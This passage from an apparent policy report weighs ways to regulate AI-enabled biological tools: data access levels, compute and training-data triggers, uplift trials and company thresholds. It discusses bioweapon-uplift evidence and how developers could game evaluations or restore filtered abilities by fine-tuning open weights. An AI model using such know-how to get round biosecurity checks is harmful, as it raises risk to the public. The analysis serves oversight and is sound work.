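Functional data are also scarcer than sequence data and take more work to produce. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that public databases held about 7 billion distinct protein sequences, but detailed knowledge of function covered a much smaller subset. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of a National Academies chapter, also describes well-curated datasets as scarce outside a few areas, such as protein sequences and structures. Regulators would have fewer laboratories to oversee if they controlled functional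 data than if they tried to control every source of sequence data.

The importance of functional data is still a hypothesis. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can learn enough from large volumes of sequence data, restricting only the higher levels would achieve much less, and the framework would need revision.

### Safeguards for researchers

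Data controls could easily become slow and arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues cite the US National Institutes of Health, whose committees can take months to decide who may use people's genetic data. Scientists have complained that some decisions seemed arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible.

Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write clear rules. The lead scientist would classify a project before collecting data, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would also apply to privately funded laboratories, which current US research policy mostly leaves out.

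A companion article in Science, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), recommends letting expert panels lift restrictions during an outbreak. According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), the article focuses on new virology data and cites existing privacy schemes as evidence that tiered access is feasible. One is the NIH's All of Us programme, which links people's genomes to their medical histories. Rivera explains that researchers who want its more sensitive data must complete training and pass an exam, and their institution must take responsibility for what they do. They do this once rather than for every project, which reduces the burden.

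### Classifying models by their data

Hanke and colleagues propose extending the data levels from data to models. A plan to train a model on any data from BDL-1 to BDL-4 would trigger a review of the model's risks and benefits before development. A model that seems likely to have a dangerous capability would also need a review, whatever its training data. They consider data an imperfect proxy but expect that using it would require less subjective judgement than predicting capability. Four of the five authors also worked on the Science article, so their support for the levels isn't independent.

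A trigger based on a model's training data could cover more data than access controls do. Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict access only to newly created data, because nobody can withdraw data that is already public. But a regulator can still ask whether a developer trained a model on older public data, and Hanke and colleagues don't limit their trigger to new data.

Epoch AI's figures give a rough idea of how many models such a trigger would flag. Epoch AI could identify training datasets for 1,009 models, of which 38 (about 4%) used GISAID, a collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences that would probably count as at least BDL-1. Ninety-three models used UniProt. Only about 2% of the protein sequences in UniProt's main database come from viruses, but a developer who used all of it would almost certainly include some BDL-1 data.

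Read literally, the trigger could therefore flag many ordinary protein models, although Hanke and colleagues expect only a small fraction to need review. Starting the trigger at BDL-3 would exempt most of these models but could miss a dangerous one trained on sequences alone. Another option is to keep the trigger at BDL-1 and let developers avoid a review by removing the sensitive data before training.

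### Leaving sensitive data out

Some developers already remove sensitive data. EvolutionaryScale left viral proteins and some other potentially concerning proteins out of the training data for the small, downloadable version of ESM3. The Arc Institute excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi from Evo 2's training data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that these exclusions made both models noticeably worse on tests involving viruses.

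Rivera says that the exclusions didn't significantly affect the general performance of the open ESM3 or of the original Evo, an earlier genome model with a similar exclusion. This suggests that developers can weaken one group of abilities without making the whole model worse. However, the tests measured predictions on a computer, not how much less useful the models would be to an attacker.

The effect of filtering training data may not last once a developer releases the weights, because other people can fine-tune the model on the missing data. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors did this with Evo 2, and its performance on tasks involving human viruses improved. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes researchers restoring missing viral data for beneficial purposes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that filtering data isn't enough on its own, and Rivera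 considers it effective only if the developer also controls access to the model and its weights.

Excluding sensitive data from training is a reasonable precaution, but it's a weak basis for declaring an open model permanently safe, because fine-tuning on that data could restore the missing ability. Hanke and colleagues propose requiring a review before anyone fine-tunes a model on sensitive data. An honest laboratory might request that review, but an attacker wouldn't. Restricting access to the data would also help by keeping it from attackers. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this could even make it safer to release models openly.

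### Objections to controlling data

Much of the relevant data is already public. Jassi Pannu, a senior author on the data-level proposals, acknowledges in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that others can fine-tune a model on excluded data that remain online. The framework would therefore do little at first about models trained on existing collections. Its value depends on how much more future datasets reveal and on whether other countries adopt similar rules, since a dataset posted abroad is just as easy to download. Rivera adds that wealthy laboratories could produce their own data while less established researchers lost access.

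Data access controls could also slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January 2020. Moderna and BioNTech were using early data to design vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Studies of how mutations changed the virus might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. An expert panel could have lifted the restrictions, but it would have had to meet and decide before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. An automatic exemption at the first sign of an outbreak would avoid that delay, but it would also open access to some of the most sensitive data.

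Scientists who develop vaccines and treatments need the same information, because they have to know how a pathogen spreads and evades immunity. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* credits large shared datasets with helping to speed up such work. The data levels would allow this research to continue under supervision, so the objection is mainly about cost and delay. *AI and the Future of Medical Countermeasures to Protect Against Biological Threats* suggests that US national laboratories could host sensitive datasets, because they already have powerful computers and secure facilities. Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report on AI and bioweapons, also favours combining large new data projects with tiered access, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

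### Scores for tools B to E

| Tool | Above 10²³ operations? | Trained on BDL-1 to BDL-4 data? |
|---|---|---|
| B: drug-design model | Probably not | Normally no |
| C: ESM3, small version | No | Largely no, because the developer filtered the data |
| C: ESM3, large version | Yes | Probably, unless the developer filtered the data |
| D: Evo 2 | Yes | Largely no, unless someone fine-tunes it on such data |
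| E: general-purpose agent | Yes, if it runs on a leading model | Often impossible for outsiders to tell |

Nobody has measured how dangerous each of these tools is, so any score for how well a criterion catches the right ones is provisional. For tools C and D, training data has one clear advantage over compute as a criterion, because it can distinguish a filtered version from one trained on sensitive viral data. Removing a small part of the data barely changes total training compute, so compute can't be used to tell the two versions apart.

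| Standard | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Catches dangerous tools | Poor: misses small specialised models and combinations | Fair for C and D; poor for B |
| Spares harmless tools | Good at 10²³ for now, because few biological models cross it | Good from BDL-3; doubtful from BDL-1 |
| An outsider can verify it | Good with the developer's records; poor without them | Fair if the developer publishes the data; poor for E |
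| Hard to game | Poor: efficient training and fine-tuning can keep the count low | Fair: removing data weakens the model, but others may restore it |

Both criteria work badly for tool B. The data levels cover viruses, so the toxicity measurements that tool B learns from count as BDL-0, as does nearly all other biological data. Rivera mentions toxicity data among the kinds that some people want to restrict, but a trigger based on such data would flag a large share of ordinary drug-design models.

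For tool E, training data is hard to check because the companies that build leading language models rarely disclose exactly what they train on. Pannu told Axios that some of these companies voluntarily exclude viral data but have no expert guidance on which data poses a meaningful risk. Even a complete list of the training data would be a poor guide to the abilities of an agent that can run someone else's protein model, since the agent gains that model's abilities without training on its data.

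## Using tested or scored capability as a criterion

Filters based on compute and training data are easy to apply, but neither directly shows what a tool can do. Regulators could instead classify tools by their capabilities. Legislators could list the capabilities that worry them, experts could score tools against such a list, and testers could measure what the tools achieve. Scoring and testing both require some kind of list, because experts and testers must first decide what to look for.

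### Lists of capabilities

Biologists have spent years deciding which experiments deserve extra scrutiny, and *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) applies that experience to AI. It takes the categories of risky research that US policy set out in 2024 and gives examples of AI capabilities that correspond to each. The concern is broadly with changes to how easily a pathogen spreads, how severe an illness it causes and whether existing immunity protects against it. The paper gives the highest priority to capabilities that could help create a pathogen transmissible enough to cause a pandemic in people, or a similar disaster among animals or plants.

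Pannu and colleagues deliberately leave out the names of pathogens. A list is easy to follow, but it goes out of date as scientists learn to move traits between organisms, and it can give officials a false sense of security. Pannu and colleagues still consider such lists useful for export controls and for limiting access to the organisms.

Tool B, the drug-design model, ranks low because the priority is on pandemics, and a poison can kill many people but doesn't spread from one victim to the next. However, the examples include designing more toxic molecules, so tool B at least appears on the list, whereas the compute and data criteria missed it.

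When the paper appeared, scientists had fully demonstrated only one of its example capabilities in the laboratory, so most of the list was a forecast. The list is also too general to classify anything by itself, since almost any protein model could "help" with something on it. Pannu and colleagues want governments to turn each capability into a standard test, with a threshold and a response known before the results come in.

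### The Global Risk Index

In September 2025 the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which relies on expert judgement. Zakaria (2026) describes the method in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The two organisations found 1,131 tools in eight categories, identified 367 that might have leading capabilities, and picked 57 of those to cover a range of tasks and designs. They scored each tool on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, then combined its scores into one rating.

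| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 61.5% of the tools in the top class, or eight of the 13, were fully open source. But availability counts towards the rating, so an open tool is more likely to reach the top class than an equally capable restricted one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that misuse-relevant capability and accessibility were not correlated, which is more telling. If developers had been holding back their most worrying tools, the more capable ones should have been harder to get.

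The 23% figure can't be used to estimate the share of all biological tools that are dangerous, because the assessors chose the 57 for being advanced. The 13 red tools make up about 1% of the 1,131, but nobody scored the other 1,074, and some of those might also have been red.

The index covers more of the test tools than earlier criteria did. Its categories include small-molecule design (tool B), protein engineering (tool C) and genome design (tool D). However, *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues) points out that the index doesn't disclose which tools the assessors scored. One argument for secrecy is that a public ranking could direct people to the most dangerous tools. But a secret score would be hard to defend as the basis for a legal class. A developer would at least need to see its own score and be able to appeal it.

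Scoring is quick because it relies on what is already known about a tool and doesn't require an experiment. Zakaria presents it as a way to decide which tools need deeper testing. But scores go out of date quickly, and RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a planned successor that would update continuously and include a calculator for developers to rate their own tools. RAND says the calculator will not serve as a safety certificate, which is sensible because a developer could get a low rating by understating what the tool can do.

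### What the tests measure

Most published tests evaluate general-purpose language models, the kind of model that runs tool E. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) reviews these tests and asks mainly how far their results fall short of estimating real-world risk. This depends largely on how much of the real task a test includes.

| Type of test | What it measures | What is still missing |
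|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A model's answers, or its work on a computer | A person who has to use the help |
| Planning trial | Whether people write better plans with a model | Anyone carrying out the plans |
| Laboratory trial | Whether beginners complete stand-in tasks | Harmful intent, a real weapon, and the need to get equipment and avoid discovery |

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that is cheap to repeat and can be given to different models. But Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which covers eight AI companies, found that models had rapidly saturated all the public benchmarks in the companies' latest reports, meaning that scores were too high to distinguish strong models from one another. SecureBio makes benchmarks that all the leading AI companies use, but its *2025 in Review* calls the link between scores and real-world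 risk an open question.

Newer benchmarks test whether models can do scientific work in addition to answering questions about it. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives AI agents tasks that require both biology and software skills, and the leading agents match or exceed human experts. In a separate demonstration, an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA.

Other researchers have given the benchmarks to people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answer written questions, and 47 people with scientific and programming backgrounds do longer computer tasks. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without. The effect is large, but the sample was small and the study covered only work done on a computer.

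### Trials of planning

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest planning trials so far. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights asked 527 people with limited scientific training to plan a hypothetical attack. Some had only ordinary internet tools, some had an unreleased AI model from the start, and others planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

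The researchers decided in advance that uplift would count as "material" only if the difference was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the scoring range, and appeared both when people planned from scratch and when they revised. By that rule, the model gave material uplift only for radiological weapons, and not in biology, where 139 people took part. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and the results of a repeat test no longer exceeded the limits.

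The biology result is reassuring but not conclusive, because each group had fewer than 50 people and the rule required uplift in two separate comparisons, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected. Experts also judged that 19% of the biology plans written with the model contained expert-level instruction. A law triggered by the quality of a model's instructions might therefore have covered this model, even though one triggered by uplift would not have.

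The baseline matters as much as the rule. In a small trial in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), participants had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Graders checked the plans for 14 elements needed in a laboratory. The comparison group also had an AI model, Kimi K3 from another developer, because Reflection wanted to know what releasing Beam would add to the models people could already use.

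That question is reasonable for a single release, but relying on it for every release could let the danger grow unnoticed. If ten successive models each gave novices 5% more help than the last, none would stand out, yet the tenth would give about 63% more than the model that preceded all ten. A fixed baseline avoids this, but eventually every new model will exceed it, including those that add nothing to what people already have.

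### A trial in the laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. All could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

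Only four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. People with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

With so few successes, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from a success rate of 6.6%. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35.

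In the earlier formula for *C*, uplift *u* is the increase in a person's chance of success. With the 6.6% baseline, the central estimate of *u* is about two percentage points, with a range from a loss of two points to a gain of nine. So even the best available trial is consistent with a *u* of zero or of several times the central estimate. It also measured *u* for volunteers in a well-stocked laboratory, who didn't have to buy equipment or hide what they were doing.

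Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat records and found a cause other than a lack of hands-on skill, often called tacit knowledge. Many readers had taken the result as proof that this skill was the real barrier. One task began with a choice of materials that participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as choosing correctly, and only 12 of them (21%) finished. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, which raises the success rate for the practical part to as much as 41%.

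The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A result from mid-2025 is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026. A new trial might still not show large uplift, because some of the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the lab work anyway.

### The companies' thresholds

AI companies already use capability as a criterion for their own models. Their safety policies set thresholds, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared three companies' biological thresholds as they stood in July.

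| Company | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage | Significantly helps expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond past catastrophes | Lower treated as crossed since Claude Opus 4, as a precaution; upper not crossed by Opus 4.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | None published | Not reached by Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 |
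| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Enables experts to develop highly dangerous new threats, or completes the whole process without people | GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 treated as reaching the lower threshold |

The lower thresholds describe roughly the same change, an increase in *N*, the number of people able to cause a disaster. The upper ones also cover increases in *S*, the severity of the disaster. Only OpenAI explicitly states a baseline, which is the tools available in 2021.

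Similar wording doesn't guarantee similar decisions. Anthropic has said it is hard to be confident whether a model passes its lower threshold. It has also said that, on a very literal reading, "many models already" give significant help of the kind its upper threshold describes, and that it will probably revise the text. A company can use wording this vague because it interprets its own policy, but a regulator that fined someone under the same wording would soon face a legal challenge.

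Anterola and colleagues would replace the wording with a common minimum based on expected harm. In simplified form, the harm that a model adds in a year is

Δ*H* = *s* × Σⱼ (*n*ⱼ *p*ⱼ *h*ⱼ with AI − *n*ⱼ *p*ⱼ *h*ⱼ without AI)

For each attack route *j*, *n* is the number of attempts, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm if it does. The multiplier *s* depends on how the developer releases the model, and is 1 for public online access, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights. The same model can therefore be acceptable under one form of release and unacceptable under another.

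They worked out illustrative figures for cyberattacks but concluded that there was too little evidence in biology to support a number. Existing tests mostly cover the early stages of an attack, where the obstacle is a lack of information. The later, physical stages could matter most, and there is no agreed way to test how AI affects them.

### Why biological tools are harder to test

Tool D takes in DNA and gives out DNA, so testers can't use the questions they can put to any chatbot. Pannu and colleagues explain that each type of biological model needs its own computational tasks for testing. For Evo 2, evaluators adapted ProteinGym, an existing set of tests on mutations. Such tests measure how well a model predicts known results, but a skilled user might do more with it than that.

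As in DNA screening, testing a dangerous design in the laboratory could itself be too dangerous. The US government has therefore asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which use harmless tasks that require the same ability. A proxy is useful only if success at the harmless task predicts success at the harmful one, and nobody can safely check that directly.

The trials would also need different participants. Most uplift trials recruit novices because they are numerous and have the most to learn from a chatbot. But growth in *S* may show only when experts use a tool, and experts are scarce and expensive. They also have good software already, so the tool would have to be compared with that. Many biological tools come from small academic groups that could not afford a trial with hundreds of participants.

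### When an agent operates the tool

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) that AI agents and biological tools may have capabilities together that testers wouldn't see by examining either alone. Besides making the tools usable by more people, an agent may help experts link several together and produce designs that would otherwise be impractical.

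An invented example shows how this could change a tool's class. Suppose that 2,000 specialists can operate a protein-design program, that one person in 10,000 would try to misuse it each year, and that the program raises a specialist's chance of success by two percentage points. It adds 2,000 × 0.0001 × 0.02, or 0.004 expected successes a year. Now suppose an agent makes the unchanged program usable by another 200,000 people. They are just as likely to try to misuse it, but it raises their chance of success by only 0.1 percentage points because they lack laboratory skills. They add 200,000 × 0.0001 × 0.001, or 0.02 expected successes a year, which brings the total to 0.024, six times as high as before.

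A class assigned at release could therefore become wrong even if the tool's developer changes nothing. It would be unfair to expect a university group to retest its model each time an AI company releases a better agent. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents such companies, makes a significant concession here. It thinks some agent developers may be well placed to test these combinations, though not to monitor every biological tool.

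It also argues that safeguards inside individual biological tools are unlikely to be enough, and recommends protection at several points, including the agent, the computers it runs on and DNA suppliers. It recommends focusing on tools that help design or modify something, and largely leaving aside those that only classify or interpret. By this criterion, a version of tool D that scores mutations for a clinic would deserve less attention than one that writes new DNA, even if both used the same weights.

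### How large the risk is

In December 2024, sceptics at the AI company Cohere and several universities reviewed the evidence on AI and biological risk. They found the research immature, often speculative and not very transparent, and concluded that the language models and biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk. This was reasonable, because a trial by the research organisation RAND, with 15 teams, had found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without language models, and no one had run a large laboratory trial.

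The US National Academies' 2025 report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, is more detailed. Its main distinction, as summarised in *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2026), is between designing single molecules and designing whole pathogens. AI tools could already design proteins with chosen properties, and potentially toxins, but they could not design a working virus from scratch, partly because functional data on pathogens are scarce. Even a good design would need skilled people to build and test it.

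Part of that assessment is now out of date. By September 2025 researchers had used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. BlueDot's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025) reports that 16 of the new viruses worked and that several were more infectious than the natural viruses used as templates. So AI can help design a functioning virus. But the experiment doesn't overturn the Academies' narrower conclusion that AI tools could not design a new agent capable of causing an epidemic. These viruses attack bacteria, and the researchers relied on natural templates and laboratory testing.

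Researchers also disagree about how much inexperience protects against misuse. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that existing models could already guide a motivated user. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) adds that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. But most beginners in the laboratory trial failed the core tasks despite having eight weeks, free materials and unlimited attempts.

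On balance, the claim that AI makes no difference has become harder to defend since 2024, especially for work on a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI systems may give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, but that larger studies need to confirm this. Biological tools have improved less dramatically, and in spring 2026 NTI described their progress as "steady, incremental". The size of the effect in a real laboratory remains unknown. Repeating the 2025 trial with current models and more participants would probably help determine it more than another benchmark would.

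### Scores for the three methods

These scores use the same four standards as those for compute and data.

| Standard | Capability list | Expert scoring | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches dangerous tools | Good in principle, but needs a way to apply it | Fair to good: covers B, C and D | Good for E in early stages; poor so far for B to D |
| Spares harmless tools | Poor unless the list sets a minimum level of help | Good: half of even the advanced tools needed no action | Good, but the tests themselves are costly |
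| An outsider can verify it | Poor: people can read the same words differently | Fair if assessors publish their method; poor while scores are secret | Good for shared benchmarks; fair for trials |
| Hard to game | Fair: developers can describe a tool narrowly | Fair with independent assessors; poor with self-assessment | Fair if someone else sets the test and baseline |

None of the three methods flags Tool A, the scan reader, because reading an X-ray is not a capability of concern. Expert scoring works best for Tool B, the toxicity predictor, because an assessor can recognise, without running the tool or counting its computations, that it is reversible.

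Testing takes by far the most resources of any method. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to find 527 participants for a test of one model. A regulator could run tests of that size on a handful of leading models each year, but not on the thousand or more biological tools already in circulation. Experts could score far more of them, but the scoring would have to be repeated as the tools and the agents that run them improved.

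A developer can also game a test by picking a generous baseline, recruiting participants who write poor prompts, or testing the model before connecting it to the biological tools its customers will use. A regulator could prevent much of this by fixing the baseline and tools in advance and having someone other than the developer run the test.

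## Drafting a rule and checking its errors

Experts can't score or test every biological model, but a regulator can use criteria that are easier to check, such as training data and compute, to decide which ones experts should examine. RAND is designing its Risk Index Observatory this way. A language model will screen technical descriptions of new tools to help select those that experts should review. A law could have the same two stages, with a filter for every tool and then an assessment of the few it flags.

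The alternative to a written rule is to let officials use their own judgment. In August 2026 the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Officials can then react quickly to a danger nobody foresaw, but developers can't tell in advance whether a release will be blocked, and outsiders can't check how often the officials are wrong.

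### The filter

The filter should use only facts that a developer knows without running an experiment. A developer would have to notify the authority, before training where possible, if any one of these statements is true:

1. **Data:** the developer trains or fine-tunes the model on data from BDL-3 or BDL-4, the two most sensitive Biosecurity Data Levels.
2. **Function:** the model designs or modifies pathogens or toxins. A model also counts if it proposes new small molecules, predicts their toxicity and will be available outside the developer's organisation.
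3. **Compute:** the developer uses more than 10²³ operations to train on biological sequences, structures or measurements, however much other data it adds.

The data criterion starts at BDL-3 because starting at BDL-1 would flag many ordinary protein models. The function criterion is mainly meant to catch tool B, the drug-design model, which the other two criteria miss. It leaves out tools that only classify or interpret, as the Frontier Model Forum largely does. It also leaves out toxicity predictors that drug companies keep for their own chemists, since few potential attackers could get hold of them. As a result, the rule would have missed the software of the chemists who reversed their toxicity filter in-house.

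The compute criterion is meant to catch large, versatile models that the other criteria might miss, such as Evo 2, whose developer removed sensitive data. It counts only the operations spent on biological data, so a developer can't avoid it by adding ordinary text. If one version of a model is flagged, the authority should review the whole family, which would include the small, downloadable ESM3 along with the large one. The rule would also cover an agent such as tool E if its provider connects it to a flagged tool. Tool A, the scan reader, meets none of the criteria.

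It is better to flag a tool when any of the three statements is true than to require all three, because an assessment can later clear a harmless tool, but nobody will look again at one that was never flagged. Suppose two criteria each catch 70% of dangerous tools and wrongly flag 3% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Flagging tools that meet either criterion catches 91% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags about 6% of the harmless ones. Requiring both criteria wrongly flags almost no harmless tools but catches only 49% of the dangerous ones.

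The rule will still miss some dangerous tools, so the authority also needs the power to review an unflagged tool on specific evidence of risk. The European Commission has a similar power to designate general-purpose models as posing systemic risk even if they fall below its compute threshold.

### What the filter's errors cost

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are 1,000 tools and 15 of them are dangerous enough to need controls. The filter catches 90% of the dangerous tools and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The number flagged is

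15 × 0.90 + 985 × 0.05 = 13.5 + 49.25 ≈ 63.

About 14 of the 63 flagged tools are dangerous, and the filter misses one or two other dangerous tools. Although the filter correctly clears 95% of harmless tools, most of the tools it flags are harmless because harmless tools far outnumber dangerous ones.

| Filter (illustrative) | Dangerous tools caught | Harmless tools flagged | Total flagged | Dangerous among them | Dangerous tools missed |
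|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 60% | 1% | 19 | 9 | 6 |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 63 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| Broad | 98% | 20% | 212 | 14.7 | 0.3 |

Moving from the narrow filter to the middle one takes about ten extra assessments for each additional dangerous tool caught, while moving from the middle one to the broad one takes about 124. If an assessment costs $50,000, also an invented figure, the second move costs about $6.2 million per additional tool.

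The money might be well spent. In the earlier worked example, a toxicity predictor that anyone could download added 1.5 expected deaths a year, and US agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. The number of qualified assessors is probably a tighter limit than money. The Global Risk Index scored 57 tools in one round, so 63 would be close to a workload that experts have already managed, but 212 would far exceed it.

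False alarms also damage trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) gives the example of BioWatch, a US programme to detect biological agents released in cities. Naturally occurring microbes often set it off, which undermined confidence in it and complicated rapid response. Only 7% of the tools flagged by the broad filter would be dangerous, and scientists who were repeatedly cleared might start treating notification as a formality.

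Nobody knows the true number of dangerous tools. If it were five instead of 15, the middle filter would flag 54 tools, and if it were 50, it would flag 93. The number of flagged tools changes proportionally much less than the number of dangerous ones, so an authority can plan its staffing without first settling how many tools are dangerous.

The assessment makes errors too. Suppose it confirms 90% of the dangerous tools it receives and wrongly restricts 10% of the harmless ones. It would then restrict about 17 tools, 12 of them dangerous. Without it, all 63 flagged tools would carry duties, so the assessment frees 44 harmless tools. But the rule then catches 81% of dangerous tools instead of 90%, because both the filter and the assessment have to catch them. Assessing all 1,000 tools would avoid the filter's misses but cost $50 million instead of about $3.1 million.

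### Who carries out the assessment

An assessment can begin with expert scoring, which requires no experiment, and move on to tests only if the score is high or the experts disagree. The remaining choice is who does the assessment.

Developers have a reason to score their own tools low, and their results can be hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that even the large AI companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Their evaluations also cover trusted access programmes less consistently, although these programmes can change a model's risk.

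For frontier models, the Belfer Center prefers licensed private auditors, an idea from the economist Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The government would set safety outcomes and license the auditing firms, which could impose requirements and fines on developers. Developers would have to buy audits, and this guaranteed demand should attract investment and skilled staff. Government agencies struggle to hire the same people because industry pays more. The Belfer Center therefore ranks direct government licensing lower, though it says this may be better than no framework.

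An auditor that depends on its clients may go easy on them, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The Belfer Center proposes that developers fund the system without choosing or directly paying their own auditors, and that auditors face limits on joining companies they have audited.

This could work well for tool E, whose developers have large revenues, but less well for tools C and D. Halstead notes that biological tools come from many research groups in several jurisdictions, and a group that gives its model away has no income from it to pay an auditor. Lu and Lewis, in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, propose centralised capability assessments that build on the work of the US and British government institutes, partly because making developers responsible for testing can hold back innovation. It seems best to have a public assessor evaluate academic tools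 and licensed auditors evaluate large companies' tools, provided both use the same tests.

The assessor should have a fixed deadline for scoring a tool, such as 30 days, and the developer may release the tool if the assessor misses it. This lets a few dangerous tools out when the assessor is slow, but without a deadline, an underfunded office could block research by not answering.

### Model, release or developer

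Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. This is practical when a few companies build the models that matter. But in biology, a developer's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its tools are. Zakaria reports that the 57 advanced tools in the Global Risk Index came from 24 countries, and that many biological tools need only modest computing resources.

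Assigning the risk level to the model works better, but it doesn't account for how people get the model. The rule should therefore set the risk level by model and base the duties on both that level and the form of release.

A tool's risk level also needs to change when the facts behind it change. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* rates protein design as a moderate risk on its own but a higher one when combined with access to DNA synthesis or automated laboratory work. A developer should request a new assessment before releasing weights, fine-tuning on sensitive data or connecting the model to laboratory equipment. If an AI company connects its agent to someone else's protein model, the company should have the combination assessed, because the protein model's developer may not know about it.

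### Managed access

Once a tool has a risk level, the main duty is to control who can use it. The most detailed scheme for this is *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), which the Nuclear Threat Initiative published in January. It is voluntary guidance, but a law could adopt its levels.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it online |
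|---|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: low | General protein or genome model without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3: medium | Designs variants of one virus commonly used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to access it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4: high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to access it |

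The level depends mainly on how far someone could misuse the tool. Carter and Butchello add three factors that may raise the level: new experimental training data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and usefulness across a wide range of organisms.

The checks on users build up in steps, which the framework borrows from DNA suppliers. To confirm that a user is identifiable and legitimate, the provider checks an email address or phone number and looks for a link to a relevant institution or group. If the user must also show a reason for access, the provider does a stricter identity check, such as a video call or government identification, and looks for a connection to science, such as publications or conference talks. For a specific project, the provider checks plans and funding documents and may contact a colleague at the same institution.

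Online access usually requires one step less because the provider keeps control of the model and can log requests, notice unusual patterns and withdraw access. Someone who receives the full model can remove built-in safeguards and pass on copies. Carter and Butchello want licences to forbid further sharing at levels 3 and 4, but a licence does little to stop a determined leaker. At level 4, a law could reasonably require the provider to keep the weights on protected computers that users cannot download from.

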